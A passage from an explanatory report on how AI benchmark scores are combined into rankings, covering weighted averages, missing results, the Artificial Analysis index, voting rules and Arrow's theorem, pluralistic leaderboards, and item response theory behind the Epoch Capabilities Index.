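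Another way to set the weights is to choose ones that reproduce people's preferences. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried this with about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks and the results of over 4,000 models. They simulated the preferences with reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers people will like. They fitted a weight for each question on small and medium-sized models, then tested the weights on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The unweighted total matched one reward model's helpfulness ranking on 54% of pairs, barely above chance, while the weighted total matched it on 78%.

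With a different reward model for helpfulness, agreement rose only from 48% to 62%, and using only the best-matching task did equally well. So the right weights depend on whose preferences they should match, and real users disagree. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found groups of Arena voters with conflicting preferences, especially across languages. A later section examines statistical models that estimate weights from the test results alone.

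### Choosing the kind of average

The arithmetic mean lets a gain on one test offset an equal loss on another, however high or low the scores are. Other averages penalise low scores on individual tests. The geometric mean is the d-th root of the product of the d scores, the harmonic mean is d divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, and the minimum counts only the lowest score.

| Average | A | B | Coding points that one biology point is worth to A | Does the ranking survive a change of unit on one test? | Does it survive adding a constant to one test? |
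|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 59 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 57.9 | 57.7 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Harmonic mean | 55.7 | 56.3 | 4 | No | No |
| Minimum | 40 | 41 | No number is enough | No | No |

A's lead shrinks under the geometric mean, and B is ahead under the other two. The exchange rates in the table are for small changes. Under the geometric mean, a 1% rise in one score offsets a 1% fall in another. A scores 40 in biology and 80 in coding, so for A one biology point offsets two coding points. All three averages are 0 for a specialist scoring (100, 0) or (0, 100), so they rank a model scoring (40, 40) above both specialists, which no weighted arithmetic mean can do.

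Changing the unit of one test doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean, because doubling every biology score, for example, multiplies every model's average by the same factor. With the arithmetic mean, the same change would double biology's weight and put B ahead. With the minimum, it would put A ahead by 50 to 41, because biology would no longer be A's worst subject. But the geometric mean does depend on where each test's zero is. Correcting the biology test for guessing moves its zero and gives B a lead of 56.0 to 48.6.

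The HDI switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so that a high income could no longer fully make up for short lives. Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula put a very low value on an extra year of life in poor countries. When income is very low, a small rise is a large percentage rise, so it can offset a serious fall in life expectancy. An average that seems to penalize low scores more heavily can therefore imply trade-offs that few people would accept if they saw them stated.

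### Filling in missing results

If nobody has tested B on cybersecurity, averaging its three known scores gives 65. Counting the missing score as zero gives 48.75, and filling it in with the other three models' average of 60 gives 63.75. B's true average is 59, so the first and third methods wrongly put B ahead of A, and the second makes B look much worse than it is.

The first method is common, and it favours models that have no results on tests they would do badly on. The *AI model leaderboard* from There's AI For That averages whatever results it has for each model from a list of eight benchmarks. It ranks Grok 3 Think, with 85.8 from three tests, above GPT 5.1, with 85.5 from four. GPT 5.1 scores higher on both tests the two models share. It ranks lower largely because it scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test for which Grok has no result. Without that score, GPT 5.1 would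 average 89.0.

Comparing each pair only on its shared tests would fix this case, but it can produce a circle where X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Vyas's *LLM Benchmarks* changes the weights instead. Its composite gives the ECI up to 30% of the weight, less if the ECI's margin of error is wide and none if a model has no ECI score. This uses the available evidence sensibly, but the exchange rates then differ between models.

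Another option is to leave missing scores blank. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, compiled scores for a gallery of 110 model designs and marked a category as unavailable if any of its tests was missing. This avoids invented scores but leaves few models to compare. In early November, only 15 of the 110 had a total on the current version of the index.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

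Version 5 of the index, released in October 2026, is a weighted arithmetic mean of four categories, each weighted 25%. No model led every test at launch.

| Test | Task | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
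| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks in a terminal | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

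The weight for AA-Omniscience is split into 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This breaks the tie between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, which scored the same when each wrong answer cancelled a right one. With the current weights, the same results would add 8.1 points to the index for Fable 5.1 and 8.4 for Fable 5, because Fable 5's lower hallucination rate more than makes up for its lower accuracy.

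The company has changed the index often. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 in January 2026 because the new version used harder tests. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the leading model, Claude Opus 5, at 63. After two revisions in September, its score was 51. Scores from different versions are not comparable, so Raschka keeps them in separate fields.

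Revisions to the index have also changed the order of models. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Artificial Analysis replaced two tests that together had 15% of the weight, and the models tied at 53. On the new terminal test, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 52.0%.

A bigger reversal came in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's new model 55 points on the version of the index then in use, fourth overall. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that this put it above GPT-6 Astra. On version 5, which came out four days after Kimi's release, Kimi scored 46 and Astra 57. The revision removed an office-work test on which Kimi had ranked third and added Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra led it by 63% to 34%. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, where Astra led by 64% to 37%, account for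 about 7 points of Astra's 11-point lead.

Artificial Analysis revised the index partly to make cheating harder. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so tests with private questions or answers now have 60% of the weight, up from 40% in early September. Kimi fell, however, because it was much weaker at scientific research, which the older index gave less weight. Moonshot itself had reported a 30-point deficit to Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, and neither that test nor HLE-Diamond is among the private ones, so the fall doesn't suggest that Kimi had been trained on the public tests. Whether the new order is better depends on how much scientific research should count.

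### The score in "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) measures how close AI systems come to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its index gives 10 points out of 100 to each of ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on decades of test results. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

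Equal weights suit the paper's purpose, since generality means breadth, and they stop a model from getting a high score through knowledge and mathematics alone. But the scores then depend on how the list divides cognition into abilities. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory has 30% of the weight. If storing and retrieving long-term memories counted as one ability, GPT-5 would score 61 and GPT-4 would score 28. The list also consists of abilities that vary separately among people, and these may be the wrong ones to use for machines.

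The choice of average matters far more here. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so a geometric mean would give each of them 0 overall and show no progress, even though GPT-5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4. The arithmetic mean more than doubles from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but it is misleading too, because a worker who can't remember anything from one day to the next is not 57% of the way to being a competent colleague. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory and would then in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

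### The case for an index

An index is much better than dominance at finding real differences in noisy data, because chance errors on different tests partly cancel out in an average. A's mean is 6.25 points higher than C's, and with 100 questions per test the standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points. This is enough to show at the 5% level that A has the higher mean, whereas showing that A is better on every test takes about 540 questions per test. A higher mean is a weaker claim than dominance, but often the one that matters. A's one-point lead over B is well within the margin of error.

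Indices also get attention. Amartya Sen at first opposed reducing human development to one number. He later recalled that Mahbub ul Haq, the economist who started the *Human Development Report*, persuaded him that only a single figure, however crude, could compete with gross national product.

Someone who refuses to publish an index still has to choose a model, and will probably weigh each model's strengths by intuition. Publishing the weights lets others dispute that judgement or substitute their own. Because Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and component scores, Raschka could work out that Mistral Large 4's score of 26 combines about 41 for knowledge work with 13 for science.

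### Checking a ranking before relying on it

The OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index under many plausible combinations of choices and reporting how much each country's rank changes. The same check is easy to run on AI models. If every set of weights is equally likely, A has a higher weighted mean than B in 61% of cases, and D has a higher one than C in 52%.

A's lead over B looks weaker still when we vary the other choices. The four averages above, each applied with biology scores either raw or corrected for guessing, give eight combinations. With equal weights, A leads in only two, the arithmetic and geometric means of the raw scores. Whether A counts as more capable therefore depends mostly on the formula. This doesn't show that B is better, because somebody also chose which alternatives to include.

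Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at its launch with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus led Astra by 4 points on HLE-Diamond but trailed by 11 in physics, if we take Astra's best published physics result. Moving about 7 percentage points of weight from HLE-Diamond to physics would erase Opus's overall lead. Kimi was 12 points behind Opus, too far to catch up through such a small change in weights.

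## Can counting wins avoid the choice of weights?

An index adds scores that have no common unit. One way to avoid this is to keep only the order of the scores on each test. Each test then serves as a ballot that ranks the models, and a voting rule combines the ballots. B comes first in biology whether the runner-up scored 74 or 5. Changing a test's units or correcting its scores for guessing makes no difference as long as the models stay in the same order.

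Social choice theory, the study of such rules, goes back to eighteenth-century France. Its most famous result, Arrow's theorem, is that no such rule has every property on a short list of reasonable ones.

### Four ways to combine rankings

The Borda count gives a model one point for every rival it beats on each test. Among A, B and D from the table of invented models, coding and mathematics both give the order A, B, D. Biology gives B, D, A, and cybersecurity gives D, A, B. A therefore gets 5 points, B gets 4 and D gets 3. Each model takes part in eight comparisons (two rivals on four tests), so their average win rates are 62.5%, 50% and 37.5%. When every model takes every test and there are no ties, the Borda count and the average win rate always give the same ranking.

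Stanford's HELM leaderboard used the average win rate for several years. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) explains that its tests used different measures, such as accuracy for exams and a word-overlap score for translation, so an average of these would be hard to interpret. The paper accepts that a win rate means little by itself, because it depends on which other models are on the list.

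Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and places X above Y if X wins on more tests. A beats B by three tests to one, and B beats D by three to one, so A should rank above D, but A and D tie at two each. If we leave out mathematics, D beats A by two to one, while A still beats B and B still beats D, so no ranking fits all three results.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
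| Coding | A | B | D |
| Biology | B | D | A |
| Cybersecurity | D | A | B |

Now A beats B by two tests to one, B beats D by two to one, and D beats A by two to one. The majorities form a cycle, so they give no ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

Real models produce such cycles too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) took HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and counted wins between each pair of models on measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Searching through sets of three measures, they found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

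The Kemeny consensus always produces a ranking. For each possible ranking, it counts how often a test puts a pair of models in the opposite order, and it chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements. On all four tests, the order A, B, D has four disagreements and every other order has at least six. On the three tests in the cycle, three rankings tie with four disagreements each. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) notes that the method can also use incomplete rankings, which helps when some models have not taken every test. However, finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large set of models.

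Voting sites such as Arena usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a rating, and the chance that X beats Y depends only on the difference between their ratings x and y. On the Elo scale,

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(x − y)/400)).

A computer then finds the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. These ratings have a big advantage over a raw win rate because a model gains more from beating strong rivals than from beating weak ones. But they rest on the strong assumption that odds multiply. If X beats Y three times out of four and Y beats Z three times out of four, the odds of X beating Z must be nine to one, or 90%. The ratings therefore can't represent a cycle. In the example above, A, B and D each win three comparisons out of six, so they get equal ratings and a predicted 50% chance in every pair, although each pair splits two to one.

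In the best Bradley–Terry fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. So if all pairs meet equally often, a model with more wins has a higher rating, and the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the Borda ranking.

### How a third model can reverse the order of two others

When the list contains only A, B and D, B beats D by 4 Borda points to 3. When C is added, B and D tie at 5 each. Suppose a fifth model, E, scores 65 in coding, 62 in mathematics, 30 in biology and 43 in cybersecurity. C dominates E, so E should be of little interest to anyone, but adding it to the list puts D ahead of B by 7 points to 6. The test scores of B and D have not changed, and B still beats D on three of the four tests.

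This happens because the Borda count measures the gap between two models by the number of places between them, so the gap depends on what other models are on the list. C and E both finish above B and D in coding and mathematics, and below both in biology, so the gap between B and D doesn't change in those subjects. In cybersecurity, C and E finish between D and B, which widens D's lead from two places to four.

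The effect also makes cheating possible. Without E, C ties with B and D for last place. Adding E moves C up to second, with 9 points, because C beats E on all four tests. C's developer could therefore raise C's rank by releasing a slightly worse copy of it.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured how often such changes occur on two older language benchmarks, GLUE (30 systems) and SuperGLUE (22 systems). They started with two random systems, added the others one by one, and counted how many times an added system changed the ranking of the first two. Under the Borda count, this happened about 8 times per run on GLUE and 5 times on SuperGLUE. Under the Copeland rule, which scores a system by its majority wins minus its majority losses, it happened about 3 times on GLUE and once on SuperGLUE. It never happened when systems were ranked by average score.

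According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), HELM switched from win rates to mean scores for its 2025 Capabilities leaderboard because win rates depended on the set of models and were too sensitive to small differences in scores.

### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that these problems have no complete cure. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for AI tests. Suppose there are at least three models and several tests, and a rule turns the tests' rankings into one overall ranking. The rule can't meet all of these conditions:

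- **Consistent and complete output.** The result ranks every pair (ties are allowed) and is transitive.
- **Agreement.** If every test puts X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence.** The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each test orders X and Y, and not on any other model.
- **No dictator.** There is no single test whose order always prevails.
- **Any rankings allowed.** The rule works whatever rankings the tests produce.

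The usual proof relies on the cycle. Call a group of tests decisive if the overall ranking must follow it whenever its members agree. All the tests together are decisive, by the agreement condition. Split any decisive group into two parts, and suppose the first part ranks the models A, B, D, the second part B, D, A, and all the tests outside the group D, A, B. Both parts put B above D, so the overall ranking must too. If the overall ranking puts A above or level with B, it must also put A above D, although only the first part does so. If it puts B above A instead, only the second part agrees. Either way, the overall ranking follows one part against all the other tests on some pair. By independence it will always follow that part on that pair, and a further step shows that it does so on every other pair as well. That part is therefore decisive, and we can keep splitting in this way until only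 one test is left, which is then a dictator.

Each method of ranking therefore gives something up.

| Method | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Borda count or average win rate | Independence |
| Bradley–Terry ratings | Independence |
| Kemeny consensus | Independence |
| Pairwise majority | Consistent output |
| Dominance | Complete output |
| Following one chosen test | No dictator |

The Kemeny consensus keeps B above D when C and E join, but in other cases adding a model reverses the order of two others. Suppose three tests rank the models A, B, D, two rank them B, D, A and two rank them D, A, B. With only A and D on the list, D wins by four tests to three. With B added, the ranking with the fewest disagreements is A, B, D, which puts A above D.

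### How unstable are real leaderboards?

Arrow's theorem shows that irrelevant changes can alter an overall ranking, but not how much to expect them to. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure this in eighteen benchmarks. They scored each benchmark's diversity from 0, when all its tests rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings look random. They then looked for the irrelevant changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

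For the eleven benchmarks that used win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would most reorder them if added. In over half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by at least half the length of the list. But seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half the length of the list was two places. The search also looked for the worst case, which is a good test of how easily someone could manipulate a ranking but a poor guide to what normally happens when new models come out.

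The other seven benchmarks used average scores, so adding a model can't change how the others rank. The irrelevant change there was instead to replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that test without changing their order on average, which has the same effect as lowering the test's weight. The worst such change reversed 54% of model pairs on OpenLLM, a varied collection with a diversity of 0.82, and 11% on GLUE, which has a diversity of 0.16. Some of these changes were extreme, since a test could lose up to 99% of its influence. When the loss was capped at half, 13% of pairs on OpenLLM were still reversed, and one model moved by 45% of the length of the list.

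The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 across the benchmarks with average scores and 0.61 across those with win rates. Some relation was bound to appear, because no reweighting can reverse a pair of models on which all the tests agree. For benchmark designers, a wide range of tests is useful because they measure different things, but the more the tests differ, the more the final ranking depends on how they are combined.

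### When tests agree enough to avoid the problem

*Beyond Arrow* questions the condition that a rule must cope with any rankings whatever. Real tests don't produce every possible pattern, and pairwise majority works well if certain patterns never occur. In a three-way cycle, each model comes first once, second once and last once. Gordienko and colleagues examine three kinds of structure that prevent this:

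- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models fit on a line, for example from small to large, and each measure has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Of any three models, the middle one on the line never comes last.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of models splits into two blocks, and each measure ranks one whole block above the other. Of any three models, one never comes second.
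- **Near-consensus.** Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

MMLU's questions on human ageing give an example of the first kind. A later version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and an earlier version of GPT-4 is the briefest. All three rankings are single-peaked if the earlier GPT-4 is in the middle of the line, and the earlier GPT-4 beats each of the other two models on two of the three measures. A majority ranking with no cycles or ties is also the Kemeny consensus, so the two methods agree here.

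The team tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures from HELM's MMLU results. In 46.5% of them, at least one of the three structures held in all 57 subjects. Each structure guarantees that pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking, but pairwise majority can be consistent without them. It gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

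These figures are less reassuring than they look because four of the six measures were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly they matched the answer, so they were almost certain to agree. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the share of consistent rankings fell to 81%. Most of the sets also had only three to five models, and the structures became rarer as the sets grew. Of 80 data sets from OpenML, a machine-learning collection, only 4 had one of the structures, although 40 gave a consistent ranking anyway.

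The measures in this study were also different ways of marking the same questions, and combining scores from different subjects, such as biology and coding, is harder. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats each subject as a voter. In each of two comparisons, one of 22 models on MMLU and one of 4,507 models on 24 reasoning tasks, a single model beat every other by majority. There may still be cycles lower in those rankings, but they don't affect first place.

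If there is no such winner, *Beyond Arrow* recommends reporting the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it. A, B and D would form such a group on the three tests in the cycle. This seems more honest than forcing a ranking, though it leaves the buyer to choose among the three.

### One leaderboard for people who disagree

In an arena, the voters are real people, and combining their votes can hide disagreements between them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In another, users have ten different rankings between them, but every pair of models gets the same split of votes as in the first. The Bradley–Terry ranking is therefore the same for both populations, with a, b and c at the top.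 That top three includes every user's favourite model in the second population, but it consists of the three least favourite models of 40% of users in the first.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that the top k places should not leave out any model that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model in those places. In the first population, f belongs in the top three because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer it to a, b and c. In experiments based on Arena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes broke this rule, and their method came much closer to following it. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. It allows the share of users who prefer an omitted model to reach at least 16/k, so it rules out nothing when k is 16 or less.

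Moondra and colleagues replace the single leaderboard with a small set of rankings. They used about 89,000 Arena votes that had a clear winner, involving 52 models and 116 languages, to fit 389 Bradley–Terry rankings, mostly for single languages, language families and types of task. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability of winning. They first picked the ranking that covered the most votes, then repeatedly added the one that covered the most remaining votes. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. Grok 4 was in the top five of the global ranking but last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages.

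It is doubtful that users fall into five groups with clear preferences. A vote counts as covered if any one of the rankings predicts it, so a very confident ranking and its reverse would together cover every vote, whatever people thought. A group needed only 50 votes to get its own ranking of up to 52 models, and with so few votes, the ratings can become extreme by chance. The team also measured coverage on the same votes it used to fit the ratings.

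The paper also reports that 72% of the clear votes were cancelled out by opposite votes on the same pair of models (its abstract says nearly two-thirds). The same share would cancel without any groups of users if everyone had a 64% chance of preferring X to Y. Language gives better evidence of differences between groups, because rankings for single languages separated the models much more sharply than rankings for random groups of votes did. But the data don't identify voters, so Moondra and colleagues could not tell lasting disagreements between people from one person's inconsistent choices.

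Even if the five rankings are right, users have to decide which one applies to them. That is easy for someone who writes only in German, but a company with customers in twenty countries must decide how much each group matters.

### What the size of a lead can add

Unlike ballots, test scores show the size of each win. C beats B by majority because it leads by 10 points in coding, 5 in mathematics and 4 in cybersecurity. B leads by 40 in biology, and B's mean is more than 5 points higher. With 100 questions per test, C's 4-point lead could easily be luck, but counting wins gives it as much influence as B's 40-point lead.

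Ignoring the size of wins makes some kinds of cheating harder. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tests a developer would have to train a model on to reach first place, assuming that the model then gets full marks on those tests and does no worse on the others. For the median model on MMLU, this took 16 of the 57 subjects under the average score, 29 under pairwise majority and between 44 and 45 under the average win rate. Going from 30% to 100% on one test adds a lot to a model's average score, but it can add at most one win over each rival. The calculation doesn't cover cheating by adding weak copies of a model, which can change rankings based on win rates but not those based on average scores.

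Using the sizes of score differences also avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rules that use nothing but the order of the models on each test. The arithmetic mean gives a complete and consistent ranking, follows the tests when they agree, has no dictator, and never changes the order of two models because of a third. But it needs a point on one test to be worth a known number of points on another. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, proves a similar impossibility for learning algorithms judged in three or more environments. If we can shift and stretch each environment's scores separately without changing anything that matters, only algorithms that follow a single environment meet the other conditions.

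Suppose one model leads another by 1 point on a test. Stretching the test's scale can turn that into a 40-point lead, so if the scale is arbitrary, only the direction of the lead is informative, and Arrow's problem returns. Escaping it requires some common scale for the tests, which means deciding how to scale the scores, the very question that counting wins was supposed to avoid.

Counting wins doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because giving each test one vote is itself a choice of weights. Among A, B and D, adding a second cybersecurity test that ranks the models in the same order as the first moves D ahead of B, by 5 Borda points to 4. Rofin and colleagues let users give each group of similar tests the same total weight, as the builder of an index can, but the choice of groups can change the result. The coding and mathematics tests rank A, B and D in the same order and together account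 for half the original votes. If we treat them as one skill and give them one vote between them, the three models tie on Borda points and form a cycle under pairwise majority.

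## Does item response theory find the right weights?

Somebody has to decide how much each test counts in an index or a vote among tests. Item response theory (IRT) seems to avoid this decision, because it estimates the weights from the test results. It assumes that a model's hidden ability and a question's difficulty determine the chance of a right answer.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

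The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. If an AI model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, then

P(right answer) = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, a model one unit above it has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every question. The difficulty therefore cancels out when we compare two models' odds on the same question, and we can compare models that took different questions if we know how difficult the questions were.

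For a whole test, the Rasch model assumes that answers are independent once we know the ability and the difficulties, so their probabilities multiply. Let yⱼ be 1 if the answer to question j is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let S be the number of right answers. The probability of the observed answers is then

e^(θS − Σ yⱼbⱼ) / Π (1 + e^(θ − bⱼ)).

The ability θ and the answers appear together only in the term θS, where S is the number of right answers. The estimate of θ, the value that makes the observed answers most likely, therefore depends only on S. It is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals S. A model that passes the two hardest questions and fails the two easiest gets the same estimate as a model that does the opposite.

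Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, also proves a converse. If ability and difficulty matter only through their difference, and the number of right answers holds all the information about ability, then the curve must be the Rasch curve. Anyone who treats average accuracy as a complete summary of ability is therefore assuming something like the Rasch model. AI testers can check this assumption much better than examiners of people can, because they can put the same question to a model many times, without it remembering the question, and measure its chance of success directly. The assumption fails if the order of the models by chance of success changes from question to question, as it does when one is strong in mathematics and weak in coding.

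### Why some questions count for more

The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination a, which sets how sharply success rises around the question's difficulty:

P(right answer) = σ(a(θ − b)).

The logarithm of the probability of all the answers is now

θ·Σ aⱼyⱼ − Σ aⱼbⱼyⱼ − Σ log(1 + e^(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))).

Only the first term contains both the ability and the answers. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

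Σ aⱼyⱼ = Σ aⱼσ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)).

If the discriminations are positive, the right-hand side rises with θ, so models that took the same questions rank by the left-hand side, which is the sum of the discriminations of the questions they got right. The two-parameter model is therefore an index whose weights come from the data.

Suppose four questions have discriminations of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 1. If a model passes only the first two, the discriminations of the questions it passed sum to 3.5. If it passes only the last two, they sum to 1.5. If every question has difficulty 0, the two models' estimated abilities are about 0.58 and −0.58. The Rasch model gives both 0, because each got two answers right. Making the last two questions much harder would change both two-parameter estimates but not their order. Among models that took the same questions, only discrimination affects the order, so a model doesn't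 rank higher because the questions it passed were harder.

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that ability in this sense is a different concept from accuracy, and that evaluators should state which they are measuring. Confusing the two can also make a result look better supported than it is. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), estimated abilities line up almost perfectly with an average weighted by discrimination. The paper points out that this follows from the equation above, so it is not independent evidence that differences between model families have disappeared.

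A three-parameter model allows for guessing by adding a floor c, so that P(right answer) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). A question's weight is then aσ/P, which depends on the ability θ. For example, an AI model that knows the answer 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random is right 40% of the time. Half of its right answers are lucky guesses, so the question has half the weight it would have without guessing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Taschetto and Fileto scored language models with a three-parameter calibration that Brazil's education authority uses for its national school-leaving exam. Those weights reflect how well each question separates human students, and the same questions may not separate AI models as well.

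### Where the weights come from

Usually nobody knows the discriminations in advance, so a computer estimates them together with the difficulties and abilities. A question gets a high discrimination if the models that pass it are mostly the ones that do well on the other questions. If strong and weak models pass it about equally often, its discrimination is near zero.

This is a good way to find faulty questions. The Stanford chapter describes work by Truong and colleagues, who searched nine benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K, for questions whose results were inconsistent with the rest of the test. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, for reasons such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording. But the chapter advises inspecting such questions before deleting them, because a low correlation can also mean that a question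 tests a separate skill.

Across the four invented models, coding and mathematics scores correlate at 0.99, but cybersecurity scores correlate at −0.78 with coding and −0.84 with mathematics. A single ability can fit these results only if the slopes for coding and cybersecurity have opposite signs. If the slope for coding is positive, D's 85 in cybersecurity lowers D's estimated ability. Testers can rule out negative slopes, but then either cybersecurity or the other two subjects would lose nearly all their weight. Adding more cybersecurity tests would turn the estimate into a measure of cybersecurity and favour D. Real benchmarks rarely have such strong negative correlations, but the weights still depend on which skill most of the tests measure.

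How much the weights matter depends on how much the discriminations vary. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compared IRT rankings with rankings by average accuracy on several benchmarks. The more the discriminations varied within a benchmark, the more the two rankings differed. This is expected mathematically, and it doesn't show which ranking is better.

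The estimates may also be unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that the standard methods come from human testing, while AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may form clusters. Many of the models tested are also closely related, for example as successive versions of one model, so fifty models may provide much less information about a question than fifty students would.

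### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known IRT-style score for AI is the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question and uses the share of tasks solved instead of a right or wrong answer:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Benchmarks whose tasks vary widely in difficulty have shallow slopes, because models pass the easy tasks at a much lower capability than the hard ones.

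Epoch AI's data from 2025 show how the curves behave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ECI of 130, Claude Opus 4.1 about 141 and GPT-5 150. On a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, they scored 7%, 69% and 87%. On the much harder FrontierMath, they scored 1%, 7% and 25%. The AIME therefore separates the first two models very well, and FrontierMath is more useful for separating the last two.

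Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty (with a strength of 0.1) on large parameter values. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The team therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks and includes only models with results on at least four.

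Least squares gives different weights from the two-parameter model. If we hold the benchmark curves fixed and ignore the penalty, the best value of C_m satisfies

Σ α_b p_b(1 − p_b)(s_b − p_b) = 0,

where s_b is the model's actual score on benchmark b and p_b is the predicted one. Each benchmark pulls the estimate up or down by the gap between the two scores, multiplied by α_b p_b(1 − p_b). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the predicted score is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%. With equal slopes, a benchmark on which a model should score 95% therefore pulls about a fifth as hard as one on which it should score 50%. A model predicted to get 95% on an easy benchmark could get only 60%, and a surplus of about 7 points on the medium one would cancel the shortfall.

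This makes sense if the shortfall is due to broken questions or a formatting problem. If the shortfall is a real weakness, the ECI largely hides it. An ordinary index uses the same weights for every model, but the ECI's weights change from model to model because each model is at a different point on each curve.

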